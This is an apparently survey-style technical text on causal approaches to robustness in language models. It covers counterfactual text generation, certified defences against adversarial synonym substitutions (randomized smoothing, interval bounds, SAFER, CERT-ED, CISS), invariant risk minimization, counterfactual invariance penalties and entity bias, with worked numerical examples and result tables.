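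Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this choice. They show that if a sampler adds independent noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total, only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities. They justify using this form of sampler by precedent, since psychologists have modelled human choices in a similar way since the 1920s. Experiments on a model's outputs cannot settle the dispute, because both rules produce the same observable frequencies.

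What the noise represents seems a better guide to whether to keep it. In the structural causal model of a restaurant review, it represents real facts about the reviewer and the evening, so there is good reason to keep it. A sampler's noise represents only the random draw. Keeping it helps produce pairs of similar texts, which can be useful. Beckers notes that Benz and colleagues (2025) use this technique to compare language models with fewer samples. But it hinders a search for a small change to the prompt that leads to a very different answer, because it favours answers close to the original. Beckers would let users add stability, or any other preference, as an explicit restriction on which outputs count. His analysis covers changes to the prompt and leaves changes to the model itself, such as the relocated Louvre, for later work.

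### Keeping a concept instead of the noise

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, accept that the original output should influence the counterfactual one, but they object to carrying over its tokens. In their example, a language model playing a text adventure meets a bear in the woods and chooses option 2, which is to hide. The counterfactual replaces the bear with a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Because the model originally chose option 2, the Gumbel method makes option 2 more likely in the jungle too, even though it now means the opposite behaviour.

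Their method, abstract counterfactuals, adds a variable Y for the meaning of an action in its context, here whether it is cautious or brave. It has three steps. The first infers the noise behind the observed value of Y, "cautious", and leaves the noise behind the token alone. The second uses that noise to work out how likely caution would be in the jungle. The third turns the concept back into an action, by weighting each action's ordinary probability by how well it fits the concept:

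P(a′ | y′) = P(y′ | a′) P(a′) / P(y′)

As an invented example of the third step, suppose that in the jungle the model would normally choose options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and that options 1 and 3 are cautious. If the second step makes caution 90% likely, options 1 and 3 share that 0.9 in their original ratio of 3 to 2, so the new probabilities are 0.54, 0.10 and 0.36. The method needs only samples from the model, so it works without access to the model's internals.

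Pona and colleagues compared abstract counterfactuals with the token-level method on 250 short biographies. They altered the internal representations of GPT2-XL, an older language model, so that it would write about women instead of men, and checked whether the person kept the same profession. When a profession classifier supplied Y, the most likely profession changed in 4% of cases with abstract counterfactuals and 40% with the token-level method. When another language model found the concepts itself, the figures were 12% and 38%, respectively. They also changed the last token of Reddit comments and tracked the emotion in the continuation. For GPT2-XL, the most likely emotion changed in 2% of cases with abstract counterfactuals and 32% with the token-level method.

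The low rates partly result from the method's design, since it conditions on the profession or emotion that is then checked for change. They also used a more independent measure, comparing the embeddings of several counterfactual texts for the same original. The texts from abstract counterfactuals resembled one another more closely in 72–82% of comparisons.

Unlike the token-level method, this method also requires the user to choose which concept to hold fixed. Pona and colleagues warn that too few categories lose important distinctions, while too many make the result hard to interpret. A rewrite that preserves the profession in a woman's biography may still change her university, her employer or the tone of the text. A concept with several discrete values also raises the problem of the four outcomes again, because its observed value does not determine the noise behind it.

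## Random noise: from pixels to an encoder's output

Comparing a text with its rewrite shows how a model responds to one change. It can't show that every change of a given kind would leave the model's answer unchanged, because an attacker may find one that the tester never tried. For images, researchers can add random noise to the pixels to prove that no such change will alter the answer. Zhao and colleagues adapt this technique to text by adding the noise to an encoder's output instead.

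### A guarantee for images

The technique is called randomized smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any image classifier f and build a second classifier g from it. To classify an image x, g makes many copies of it, adds fresh Gaussian noise to every pixel of each copy, runs f on all of them and returns the most common answer:

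g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + ε) = c), with ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and I means that each pixel gets its own independent draw. Let p_A be the probability of the most common class and p_B that of the runner-up. Then g gives the same answer for every image whose straight-line distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A, so the formula simplifies to R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

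The two-class case also shows why the guarantee holds. Suppose f outputs "cat" for 95% of the noisy copies, which form a round cloud centred on the picture. An attacker who shifts the picture shifts the cloud with it. The shift does the most damage if the other 5% all lie beyond a flat boundary in the direction of the shift. That boundary is 1.64σ from the centre, because a normal variable is less than 1.64 standard deviations above its mean 95% of the time. If the shift is shorter than this, the centre of the cloud stays on the "cat" side, and so does more than half of the cloud. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other arrangement is worse. They also prove that the radius can't be enlarged without knowing more about f, since a classifier with this flat boundary would fail just beyond it.

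On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier was provably correct for 49% of images against any change of length up to 0.5, and for 37% against changes up to 1.0. A change of length 1.0 could take one pixel from black to white or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255. More noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but hides more of the picture. At the noise level that worked best for changes up to 3.0, the classifier got only 44% of unaltered images right, compared with 67% at the lowest noise level.

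Zhao and colleagues read this procedure as backdoor adjustment. They let the base classifier stand for p(y | x, n), the probability of a label given the input and the confounder, and the Gaussian distribution for p(n). The smoothed classifier then computes

E[f_y(x + n)] = ∫ p(y | x, n) p(n) dn = p(y | do(x))

In this interpretation, each noisy copy shows the same input under a different value of the confounder, and averaging over the copies removes the confounder's influence. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) repeats this interpretation. The guarantee depends less on whether the interpretation is correct than one might expect.

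### Ten words, ten million texts

The radius is useful only if the attacker's changes have a length and that length is small, and changes to words meet neither condition. In the usual attack on text, the attacker replaces any number of words with synonyms from a fixed list, hoping to change the classifier's answer without readers noticing. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), one of the attacked classifiers correctly labelled a review negative when it began "I've finally found a movie worse than", but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

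Checking every combination is feasible only for very short texts. If each of ten words has five options, the original and four synonyms, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 possible texts. Jia and colleagues counted the variants of IMDB film reviews under their own synonym list and found a median of 10³¹ and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. Training on a random sample of variants gives only limited protection. When they searched for harmful combinations with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most promising substitutions, the accuracy of a convolutional network with ordinary training fell to 8%. Adding four random variants of each review to the training set raised this to 35%.

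Jia and colleagues therefore used interval bound propagation to compute a bound that covers all the variants at once. Another 2019 paper, *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, applied the method to changes of single characters as well as words. For each word in the review, the method finds the lowest and highest value of each embedding coordinate across all permitted replacements. If "rude", "curt" and "brusque" have 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 in some coordinate, the interval is [0.2, 0.5]. The method then propagates the intervals through the network layer by layer. For example, a unit that computes 2a − b, with a in [0.2, 0.5] and b in [0.1, 0.4], gives a result between 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0 and 2 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.9. If the model still predicts the correct label at the unfavourable end of the final interval, no combination of synonyms can change the prediction.

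When training also narrowed the intervals, a convolutional network reached 74.2% certified robust accuracy on IMDB, meaning that it classified that share of reviews correctly and provably kept the same answer under every permitted change. The genetic search, which can only overestimate robustness, gave 75.0%, so the true figure could be only slightly higher than the certified one. This training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

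Interval bounds work badly in deep networks. The intervals together form a box, which also contains points that correspond to no text, such as one with its first coordinate from "curt" and its second from "brusque". Each layer adds more such points, and the box grows. When Zhao and colleagues tried interval bounds on BERT, the bounds became too loose to certify anything.

### Smoothing with random edits

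Smoothing avoids this problem because it treats the classifier as a black box, whatever its depth, but it needs a kind of noise that makes sense for words. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) replaces the Gaussian noise with random synonyms. Its smoothed classifier swaps each word for a random member of a set of similar words, repeats this many times and returns the most common label.

The guarantee comes from overlap between the sets. If the attacker changes "film" to "movie", and the two words have nearly the same set of random replacements, then the random versions of the attacked review are nearly the same as those of the original. Let q be the share of a word's set that it has in common with that of its least similar synonym. Changing several words can then alter the probability of any label by at most

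1 − (q₁ × q₂ × ... )

The answer is safe if the top label leads the runner-up by more than twice this bound. If ten words each have an overlap of 0.99, the bound is 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096, and a lead of 0.2 is enough. With an overlap of 0.9, the bound is 0.65, and the required lead of 1.3 is impossible because probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

The sets must therefore overlap almost completely, so they have to be large. Ye and colleagues build them by following chains of synonyms and keeping the 100 closest words. Such chains can reach words with very different meanings. When Jia and colleagues merged every word in their 50,000-word vocabulary with its neighbours, its neighbours' neighbours and so on, one group contained 19,122 words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The sets need to be large enough to overlap but small enough to exclude words that change the meaning.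 With a convolutional network on IMDB, SAFER certified 66% of reviews with sets of at most 20 words, 81% with 100 and 65% with 1,000. With BERT and sets of 100, it certified 87.35%.

SAFER covers only substitution, so adding a single word to a review voids its guarantee. In *Text-CRS*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023) cover four operations, each with its own noise. They sample synonyms from a distribution that favours the closest ones, shuffle words uniformly for reordering, add Gaussian noise to the embeddings for insertion, and set random embeddings to zero for deletion. They report an average certified accuracy of 81.7% over several datasets and attacks.

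Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024), in *CERT-ED*, object that these guarantees don't cover arbitrary edits. If an attacker may insert, delete or substitute any word, Text-CRS certifies zero edits for any text longer than two words. Their classifier instead deletes each word at random with a fixed probability p, often 90%, labels what remains, and again takes the most common label over many runs.

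The proof for substitutions is short. Suppose the attacker changes r words. With probability pʳ, random deletion removes all of them and leaves the same text as if there had been no attack. The probability of each label can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ, so the attack cannot change the answer if the top label leads by more than 2(1 − pʳ). If the lead is 0.9 and p is 0.9, this allows five changes, since 0.9⁵ = 0.59 and the bound requires more than 0.55. The same radius holds when the edits include insertions and deletions. At this deletion rate, the radius cannot exceed six even for a classifier that always gives the same answer, because 0.9⁷ is below 0.5. The median radius that Huang and colleagues found was also six for spam detection and for one of their two datasets of unreliable news.

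For IMDB the median was two edits, and accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 93.5% to 88.3%. That loss is small given that the classifier receives only about 23 words of an average 231-word review. Short texts are affected more. In 48% of the runs, none of the seven words about the lobster and the rude waiter would remain.

A guarantee against arbitrary edits has a drawback peculiar to language, because two edits are enough to insert "not" or replace "excellent" with "terrible", which may change the correct label. If the label changes, the smoothed classifier is still guaranteed to give its old answer, which is now wrong. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a few edits can change the meaning in some tasks, and that sentiment may depend on a single adjective. In causal terms, their certificate proves invariance, and a classifier can be too invariant to pass a sensitivity test.

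### Gaussian noise after the encoder

Embeddings make it possible to use Gaussian noise again, because replacing a word with a synonym shifts its vector by a measurable distance. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, add noise to the embedding of every word. Their method, Text-RS, also pulls the embeddings of synonyms together during training and learns how much noise each word should get. For a fixed level of confidence, the noise has to grow in proportion to the shift. If the attacker replaces m words and each embedding shifts by the same distance, the total shift is √m times as long as a single one, by Pythagoras' theorem. Protecting against 100 substitutions therefore takes ten times as much noise as protecting against one.

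The Text-RS evaluation measured accuracy under actual attacks, so the figures are not certified accuracies. With a convolutional network, accuracy on IMDB stayed between 81% and 85% under five attacks. With BERT, accuracy fell from 91% to about 40% under three other attacks, which use a language model to propose changes that fit the context.

Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing (CISS), a four-part method from Zhao and colleagues, adds the noise one stage later, after an encoder has combined information from several words. The encoder can learn to give all the variants of a review nearly the same output, so the total shift stays small no matter how many words change.

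A shallow convolutional network s turns the review x into a vector s(x). Because it is shallow, interval bounds still work, and they give a lowest value lᵢ and a highest value uᵢ for each coordinate over all permitted synonym combinations. The bounds yield a maximum distance that any variant can lie from the original:

R̂ = √( Σᵢ max(uᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − lᵢ)² )

The method then adds Gaussian noise to s(x), and the rest of the network classifies the result. In the experiments, the rest of the network was BERT with a small convolutional decoder in front, because BERT normally takes words as input. The smoothing theorem makes no assumptions about what follows the noise, so interval bounds don't have to be computed through BERT.

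Training minimises two losses. The first is the usual classification loss on noisy vectors, which rewards correct answers. The second compares the shift R̂ with the radius R:

max(0, R̂ − R + m)

The second loss is zero once the radius exceeds the shift by the margin m. Otherwise, it trains the encoder to place synonyms closer together and the classifier to become more confident. The encoder could easily lower this loss by mapping all reviews to almost the same point, but the noise would then hide the differences between good and bad reviews, and the first loss would rise.

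This balance also makes the choice of σ almost irrelevant. If the noise doubles, the encoder can compensate by doubling its outputs. When Zhao and colleagues varied σ from 0.5 to 4, certified accuracy on YELP, a dataset of business reviews, stayed between 90.1% and 90.5%. The weight of the second loss matters much more. When they cut it from 4 to 0.25, certified accuracy fell from about 90% to 73% on YELP and from 75% to 48% on IMDB.

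Finally, to compute the certificate, Zhao and colleagues run the classifier on 50 noisy copies to pick the top class and on 30,000 more to find a lower bound on its probability, p_A, that holds with 99.9% confidence. If σ Φ⁻¹(p_A) is at least R̂ when p_A is set to this bound, no permitted synonym combination can change the answer, at that confidence level.

As an example, take σ = 1 and a lower bound of 0.95, so the radius is 1.64. Suppose the encoder has only two output coordinates. For one review, the furthest that synonyms can move them is 0.9 and 1.2, so

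R̂ = √(0.9² + 1.2²) = √2.25 = 1.5

and the certificate holds. For a second review with the same p_A, the distances are 0.8 and 1.5, which gives R̂ = √2.89 = 1.7, and the certificate fails. In the worst case that the theorem allows, the top class would keep a probability of Φ(1.64 − 1.5) ≈ 0.56 for the first review but only Φ(1.64 − 1.7) ≈ 0.48 for the second.

The second review may still be safe, because the box around its encodings contains points that no text maps to, and BERT's real decision boundary is unlikely to be the worst possible one. Slightly higher confidence would be enough to certify it, since a p_A of 0.956 gives a radius just above 1.7.

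### Certified accuracy and unseen attacks

Zhao and colleagues compared CISS with interval bounds on a convolutional network and with SAFER on BERT. All three used the synonym list of Jia and colleagues, and the attacker could change any number of words. The table also gives results for two attacks that were not used in training. In the syntactic attack, a program paraphrases the review with a different sentence structure, and in the editing attack it repeats, deletes and replaces words. Zhao and colleagues strengthened both with synonym substitution.

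| Accuracy (%) | Interval bounds | SAFER | CISS |
|---|---|---|---|
| YELP, synonyms only (certified) | 83.81 | 80.63 | 90.58 |
| YELP, with syntactic attack | 73.7 | 67.1 | 80.7 |
| YELP, with editing attack | 75.3 | 69.0 | 83.1 |
| IMDB, synonyms only (certified) | 68.60 | 69.20 | 76.45 |
| IMDB, with syntactic attack | 67.7 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| IMDB, with editing attack | 67.1 | 66.2 | 74.3 |

CISS leads by about seven percentage points on both datasets. An actual synonym attack gave a similar ranking, with CISS at 91.7% on YELP and 78.3% on IMDB. The same attack reduced undefended BERT to 50.1% and 5.7%.

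Certified accuracies are comparable only when the permitted changes are the same. SAFER certifies 87.35% of IMDB reviews in its own paper and 69.20% here, where the synonym list is more complicated. Jia and colleagues reach 74.2% with interval bounds, but they discard substitutions to which a language model assigns too low a probability in context. Without that filter, interval bounds reach 68.60% here.

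It is less clear what the figures for unseen attacks measure. Zhao and colleagues call them certified accuracy against word substitution in the table caption, but describe the 80.7% as empirical robustness in the abstract. Both descriptions could be accurate if the researchers first paraphrased each review and then certified the paraphrase against synonyms. Either way, the interval bounds cover only the synonym list, so they prove nothing about paraphrasing itself, and another paraphrasing program might lower accuracy more.

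All these certificates apply to classifiers that choose from a short list of labels. Jia and colleagues left open whether interval bounds could be useful for systems that generate text, such as translators. Smoothing is hard to apply to such systems because it depends on many noisy runs giving the same answer, and two runs of a model that writes freely seldom produce the same paragraph. The number of runs is also an obstacle for large models. CISS needs access to the network's internals to add its noise, whereas SAFER and CERT-ED change only the text and can use any classifier that accepts queries.

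### Does the noise remove a confounder?

The proof of the certificate doesn't use the causal graph. It uses interval bounds to show that every variant of the review lies within R̂ of the original, and the smoothing theorem to show that the answer stays constant within R. The certificate would therefore be just as valid if the label caused the text, as in the clinical notes.

The equation that links smoothing to p(y | do(x)) is also doubtful. In the causal graph, the reviewer's style N affects both the text and the verdict. The Gaussian noise comes from a random number generator after the reviewer has finished writing, and affects neither. In the training data, therefore, the noise carries no information about the label, and

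p(y | x, n) = p(y | x)

Averaging this over the noise gives p(y | x) again, the observational probability that the method was supposed to replace. In the earlier example of the jargon-laden review, the probability of a negative verdict was 0.67 under observation and 0.46 under intervention. With the Gaussian noise, the probability is 0.67 for every noise value, so the average is also 0.67.

The classifier receives only the sum of the review's encoding and the noise, s(x) + n, although this calculation assumes that it has the review and the noise separately. The sum doesn't identify the review exactly, so the classifier's prediction is a blend of the predictions for reviews with similar encodings. Blending can weaken the influence of jargon, but it weakens the influence of "excellent" just as much if both shift the encoding by the same distance.

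An experiment on images supports this objection. In *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024) trained a smoothed classifier to sort handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9). The digits were red or green, and colour predicted the label in training, but the relation was reversed in testing. The classifier was right for only 21% of the test images, when guessing would have given 50%, so it was evidently still following the colour. On digits without colour it scored 72%. Gaussian noise had not removed a simple confounded feature even from images, the kind of data the method was designed for. Qiao and colleagues therefore trained an encoder to find features whose relation to the label stays the same across datasets, and applied smoothing only afterwards.

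The results under unseen attacks give little support to Zhao and colleagues' claim that noise in the semantic space removes confounders beyond the synonym list. On YELP, the syntactic attack lowers the accuracy of CISS by 9.9 points and that of interval bounds, which use no noise, by 10.1. On IMDB, the losses are 2.1 and 0.9. CISS is more accurate under the unseen attacks mainly because it was already more accurate against synonyms. A cleaner test would be to train the same encoder and BERT with and without the noise and compare them on reviews in which jargon no longer correlates with bad verdicts.

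CISS can still reduce a model's reliance on style through its second loss. If the synonym list pairs a critic's term with a plainer word, training brings their encodings together, so the classifier has less opportunity to use the difference. Because this protection comes from a list that someone wrote, it extends only to the stylistic habits the list covers, which don't include a critic's longer sentences.

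### "Hot dog" and "warm dog"

The list gives synonyms for each word separately, a weakness that better noise can't fix. "Warm" is a reasonable substitute for "hot" in "hot soup", so the permitted variants of a review that praises a "hot dog" may include one that praises a "warm dog". The certificate then covers a text that nobody would write, and the encoder has to use some of its capacity to make that text harmless. Jia and colleagues' language-model filter would probably exclude it, but Zhao and colleagues don't use such a filter.

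Nonsense of this kind only makes certification harder. A substitution that produces a sensible text with a different meaning is a worse problem. "Cold" is close to "cool" for a drink, but replacing "cool" with "cold" in "a cool waiter" turns praise into criticism. A classifier certified to give both versions the same label must be wrong about one of them, yet certified accuracy counts this as a success because the evaluation assumes that synonyms preserve the label.

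The list also omits many changes that preserve the meaning. Substituting one word at a time can't turn "Excellent lobster and decor" into "The lobster and the decor were both excellent", because the length and word order change. The certificate covers a set of texts generated from a list of single words, which doesn't account for how words combine.

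## Training a model to ignore a spurious feature

Researchers can train a model to ignore a spurious feature by penalising it for using that feature, instead of certifying the model against a list of substitutions. This requires information about which features are spurious. Researchers can build this information into image data, but text rarely provides it.

### Coloured digits

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses differences between datasets to identify spurious features. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. Grass predicts "cow" in both countries but not equally well, whereas the animal's shape should predict it equally well everywhere. The paper calls each dataset an environment, and its method tries to keep only the features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

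The network computes a representation Φ(x), from which a classifier w predicts the label. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a Φ on which one and the same w is the best possible classifier in every environment. Finding it exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment inside the main one. The practical version therefore lets Φ produce the final score, fixes w at the number 1, and checks whether any environment would prefer a different number. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, training minimises

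Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (dRᵉ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero when making all the scores slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment.

In their main experiment, Arjovsky and colleagues sort handwritten digits into low and high, as Qiao and colleagues later did. Unlike Qiao and colleagues, they flip a quarter of the labels at random, so shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy. They then colour each digit red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment.

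For a classifier that uses only colour, the best score (the log-odds of the label) is log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first training environment and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second. The best single score for the pooled data is log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second, so the derivatives are 0.087 and −0.087. For a classifier that uses only shape, the best score is log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both environments, so both derivatives are zero. The colour classifier's ordinary loss, summed over the two environments, is lower by 0.28, and its squared derivatives add up to 0.015. The penalty weight λ must therefore exceed about 19 before the shape classifier beats this colour classifier.

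| Accuracy (%) | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ordinary training on grey digits | 73.5 | 73.0 |

IRM came within about six points of the classifier that never saw colour, although nobody had told it that colour was the problem.

The experiment suits the method well because colour can be changed without changing a digit's shape, and the experimenters set the correlation between colour and label in each environment. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) uses a text version that keeps both advantages. It adds an exclamation mark or a full stop to sentences from film reviews, and the punctuation disagrees with the label in 10% and 20% of the sentences in the two training environments and in 90% of the test sentences. IRM came close to the best possible result when a quarter of the labels were flipped,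 but when none were flipped, its test accuracy was far below that of the variant the paper proposes.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can miss natural invariances, generalise worse than ordinary training and depend heavily on the particular sample. *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) finds that on a harder set of coloured digits, IRM, like ordinary training, becomes more likely to rely on colour as colour's correlation with the label grows. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) gives theoretical reasons for such failures. With too few training environments, a predictor that uses only spurious features can have a lower training loss than the invariant one. Non-linear models can fail unless the training environments nearly cover the test environments.

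### Why text seldom comes in environments

Different people wrote the digits in the standard benchmark under different conditions, so the data originally came divided into environments. The benchmark's creators removed that division by shuffling the writers together. Text corpora often have the same defect because they pool documents from many sources. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that splitting pooled data at random is useless, because both halves follow the same distribution. Splitting it by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance that IRM is meant to find.

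Natural divisions of text, such as by website or product category, differ in too many ways at once. If product categories served as environments, IRM would penalise not only the jargon but also "boring", because that word's weight as evidence differs between books and kitchen appliances.

One would probably also need many environments. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM finds the true invariance if the number of sufficiently varied environments exceeds

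d − r + d/r

where d is the number of input features and r the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. BERT describes a text with 768 numbers, and a linear representation that kept half of them would need more than 768 − 384 + 2 = 386 environments. They call the theorem pessimistic, since two environments are often enough in practice. But their digits had only one spurious feature, and a text can have dozens.

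Researchers applying IRM to text have had to supply the environments. *Invariant Language Modeling* (2021) treats the main body of a language model as Φ and its output layer as w, and trains on data divided into environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) creates environments for text classification by varying the strength of the spurious correlation, which requires already knowing what the spurious feature is. *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning* (2020) warns that the relation between a comment's features and its toxicity may also differ between environments, which would leave fewer invariant relations for IRM to find.

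### Comparing groups of texts

Someone who already knows the spurious feature can label it and do without environments. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, call this extra label Z. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

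Counterfactually augmented data can enforce counterfactual invariance directly, but someone has to write X(z′). Veitch and colleagues derive a consequence of the definition that can be checked on ordinary texts. Let X⊥ be the part of the text that Z does not affect. A counterfactually invariant predictor can depend only on X⊥, so if X⊥ is statistically independent of Z, the prediction must be too. Whether X⊥ is independent of Z depends on the causal direction between text and label.

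Suppose Y records whether readers found a product review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label. Sentiment and votes may share a cause U, such as the type of product, if people who buy books both write kinder reviews and vote more generously. The path between X⊥ and Z is then

X⊥ → Y ← U → Z

Two arrows meet at Y, which makes it a collider. A collider blocks the path because two separate causes of a vote carry no information about each other until one knows how the vote went. The prediction must therefore be independent of Z:

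f(X) ⊥ Z

Now suppose Y is the star rating of a film and Z its genre. The reviewer's opinion causes the text, and fans of romantic comedies may rate all films more highly than fans of horror do. The path becomes

X⊥ ← Y ← U → Z

Nothing blocks it until one fixes Y, so the condition must hold separately among reviews with the same rating:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y

Using the wrong condition can do harm. Suppose 70% of romantic comedy reviews are favourable, but only 30% of horror film reviews are. A perfect classifier would label reviews favourable at the same rates. Requiring its predictions to be independent of genre, f(X) ⊥ Z, would penalise it for being right, even if it ignores genre completely. Zhao and colleagues drew the arrow from review to verdict, so their graph of film reviews would require this condition.

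The conditional version can also apply when the text causes the label, if the correlation comes from how the data were selected and the parts of the text that Z affects don't help predict Y once X⊥ and Z are known.

To impose either condition, training needs a measure of how much two groups of outputs differ. Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It relies on a similarity k(a, b) that is 1 for equal outputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

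MMD² = E k(a, a′) + E k(b, b′) − 2 E k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are outputs for random texts with Z = 0, and b and b′ are outputs for random texts with Z = 1. If both groups have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero. If the outputs within each group are identical, and the similarity between the two groups' values is 0.4, the result is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.2.

The marginal penalty is the MMD between all texts with Z = 0 and all texts with Z = 1. The conditional penalty is the sum of the MMDs computed separately for each label. Training adds the chosen penalty, times a weight, to the ordinary loss. Veitch and colleagues compute the MMD on the logarithms of the model's output probabilities. Earlier methods for adapting a model to a new domain matched internal representations in a similar way. In both cases the penalty compares numbers, so it has a gradient, and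 no text in one group has to be a rewrite of a text in the other.

### Helpful votes, clothing and negation

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on BERT, starting with an artificial feature that they could change exactly. In Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, they attached one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the". They selected reviews so that the suffix predicted the rating, which left 13,315 for training. A reviewer's opinion causes the text, so the conditional penalty is the right one. Swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted labels with the conditional penalty, compared with 2.8% for the best model with the marginal penalty. The marginal penalty could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but only by making the classifier very inaccurate.

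The next experiments treated sentiment as the feature to ignore, using a review's star rating as a proxy. One classifier, trained on 58,393 reviews, predicted whether readers found a review helpful. Another, trained on 157,616, predicted whether the product had the tag "Clothing". In both training sets, the label was 1 for 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones. Classifiers trained without a penalty learned this relation and lost accuracy as the test data moved away from it. In test data where 80% of positive reviews were helpful, the helpfulness classifier did worse than chance. The penalty that matched the causal direction gave the best accuracy on such shifted data, but somewhat lower accuracy on data like the training set.

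The researchers also swapped positive and negative adjectives in the reviews. The matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap. On the clothing task, where the product causes the text, the marginal penalty made predictions more sensitive than they were with no penalty.

For natural language inference, Z recorded whether a negation word was present, and the researchers measured accuracy on the worst of the six combinations of label and negation. The annotators wrote their sentences to fit a given label, so again the conditional penalty should be the right one. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst combination and reduced overall accuracy only slightly, while the marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the penalty was too strong, the model gave the same answer for every pair of sentences, which satisfies the independence condition but scores 0%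 on the worst combination.

Independence is necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, because independence concerns groups of texts and invariance concerns each text. Suppose half of all film reviews are long, whatever the genre or rating. A classifier that answers "favourable" for long reviews of comedies and short reviews of horror films gives that answer for half of each genre. It satisfies both conditions, yet changing only the genre would reverse every answer. The ordinary loss would rule out this classifier because it is useless for predicting ratings, but smaller effects that cancel in the same way could survive. A classifier can also satisfy the conditions without being invariant when the training data lack some values of Z, or when the causal graph omits a common cause of Z and the text.

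Counterfactual invariance can also remove useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which is more helpful. Because sentiment affected the length, a predictor of helpfulness that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore length, even if length is useful in every domain.

### Names as shortcuts

Comparing groups is practical when Z has two values, but the name of a person or company can take thousands. Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, whether the sentence "Bill Gates went to Microsoft Building 99" presents Gates as a founder or a visitor. The model answered "founder", relying on what it had learned in training about the names and ignoring the sentence.

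Hiding names from a model stops it from using them as a shortcut, but also removes useful information, such as whether a place is a city or a country. Wang and colleagues want to keep the information a name shares with similar names and remove only what is specific to it. They justify this as a backdoor adjustment that averages over names.

Text violates the positivity assumption here, because a sentence that mentions Bill Gates never occurs with any other name in his place. Researchers have argued that the arrow between name and context may point either way, since data cannot distinguish the two graphs. But the adjustment, which averages over names, would not give p(y | do(x)) if the context determined the name, because the name would then be an effect of the text.

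The method itself works on embeddings. For each token of a name, it finds the three tokens with the nearest embeddings and forms the convex hull of all four points, which consists of every weighted average of them:

e′ = a₀e₀ + a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + a₃e₃, with all aᵢ ≥ 0 and a₀ + a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 1

During training, a random point from the hull replaces the token's embedding. After training, the centre of the hull replaces it. In an invented example with four tokens, one coordinate marks people and is 1 for every token, while another marks Microsoft and is 0.8 for the original token and 0 for its three neighbours. If the centre is the plain average, the first coordinate stays at 1 and the second drops to 0.2. No word has this embedding, so editing the text could not produce the same change.

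Wang and colleagues tested the method on reading comprehension and on relation extraction, which means identifying how two named things are related. They evaluated each model on ordinary data and on data with replaced names.

| Training method | Relations, ordinary | Relations, replaced names | Reading, ordinary | Reading, replaced names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 71.1 | 62.3 | 79.1 | 63.1 |
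| names hidden | 61.4 | 61.9 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| random names of the same type | 66.6 | 65.8 | 76.4 | 70.8 |
| convex hull | 70.8 | 68.0 | 77.0 | 72.2 |

The scores are F1, which combines precision and recall, for relations, and the percentage of exactly matching answers for reading comprehension. The hull gives the best results on replaced names, but simple substitution accounts for most of the gain. For reading comprehension, the training data already contained substituted answers when the hull was applied, so the hull itself added closer to 1.4 points than to the full 9.1.

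Because the two language models have no embeddings for whole names, the method treats "Bill" and "Gates" separately. The neighbours of "Gates" in embedding space could therefore include words for doors as well as surnames, which would obscure the information the hull should preserve. On relation extraction, using too few neighbours left the bias in place, and using too many removed useful information.

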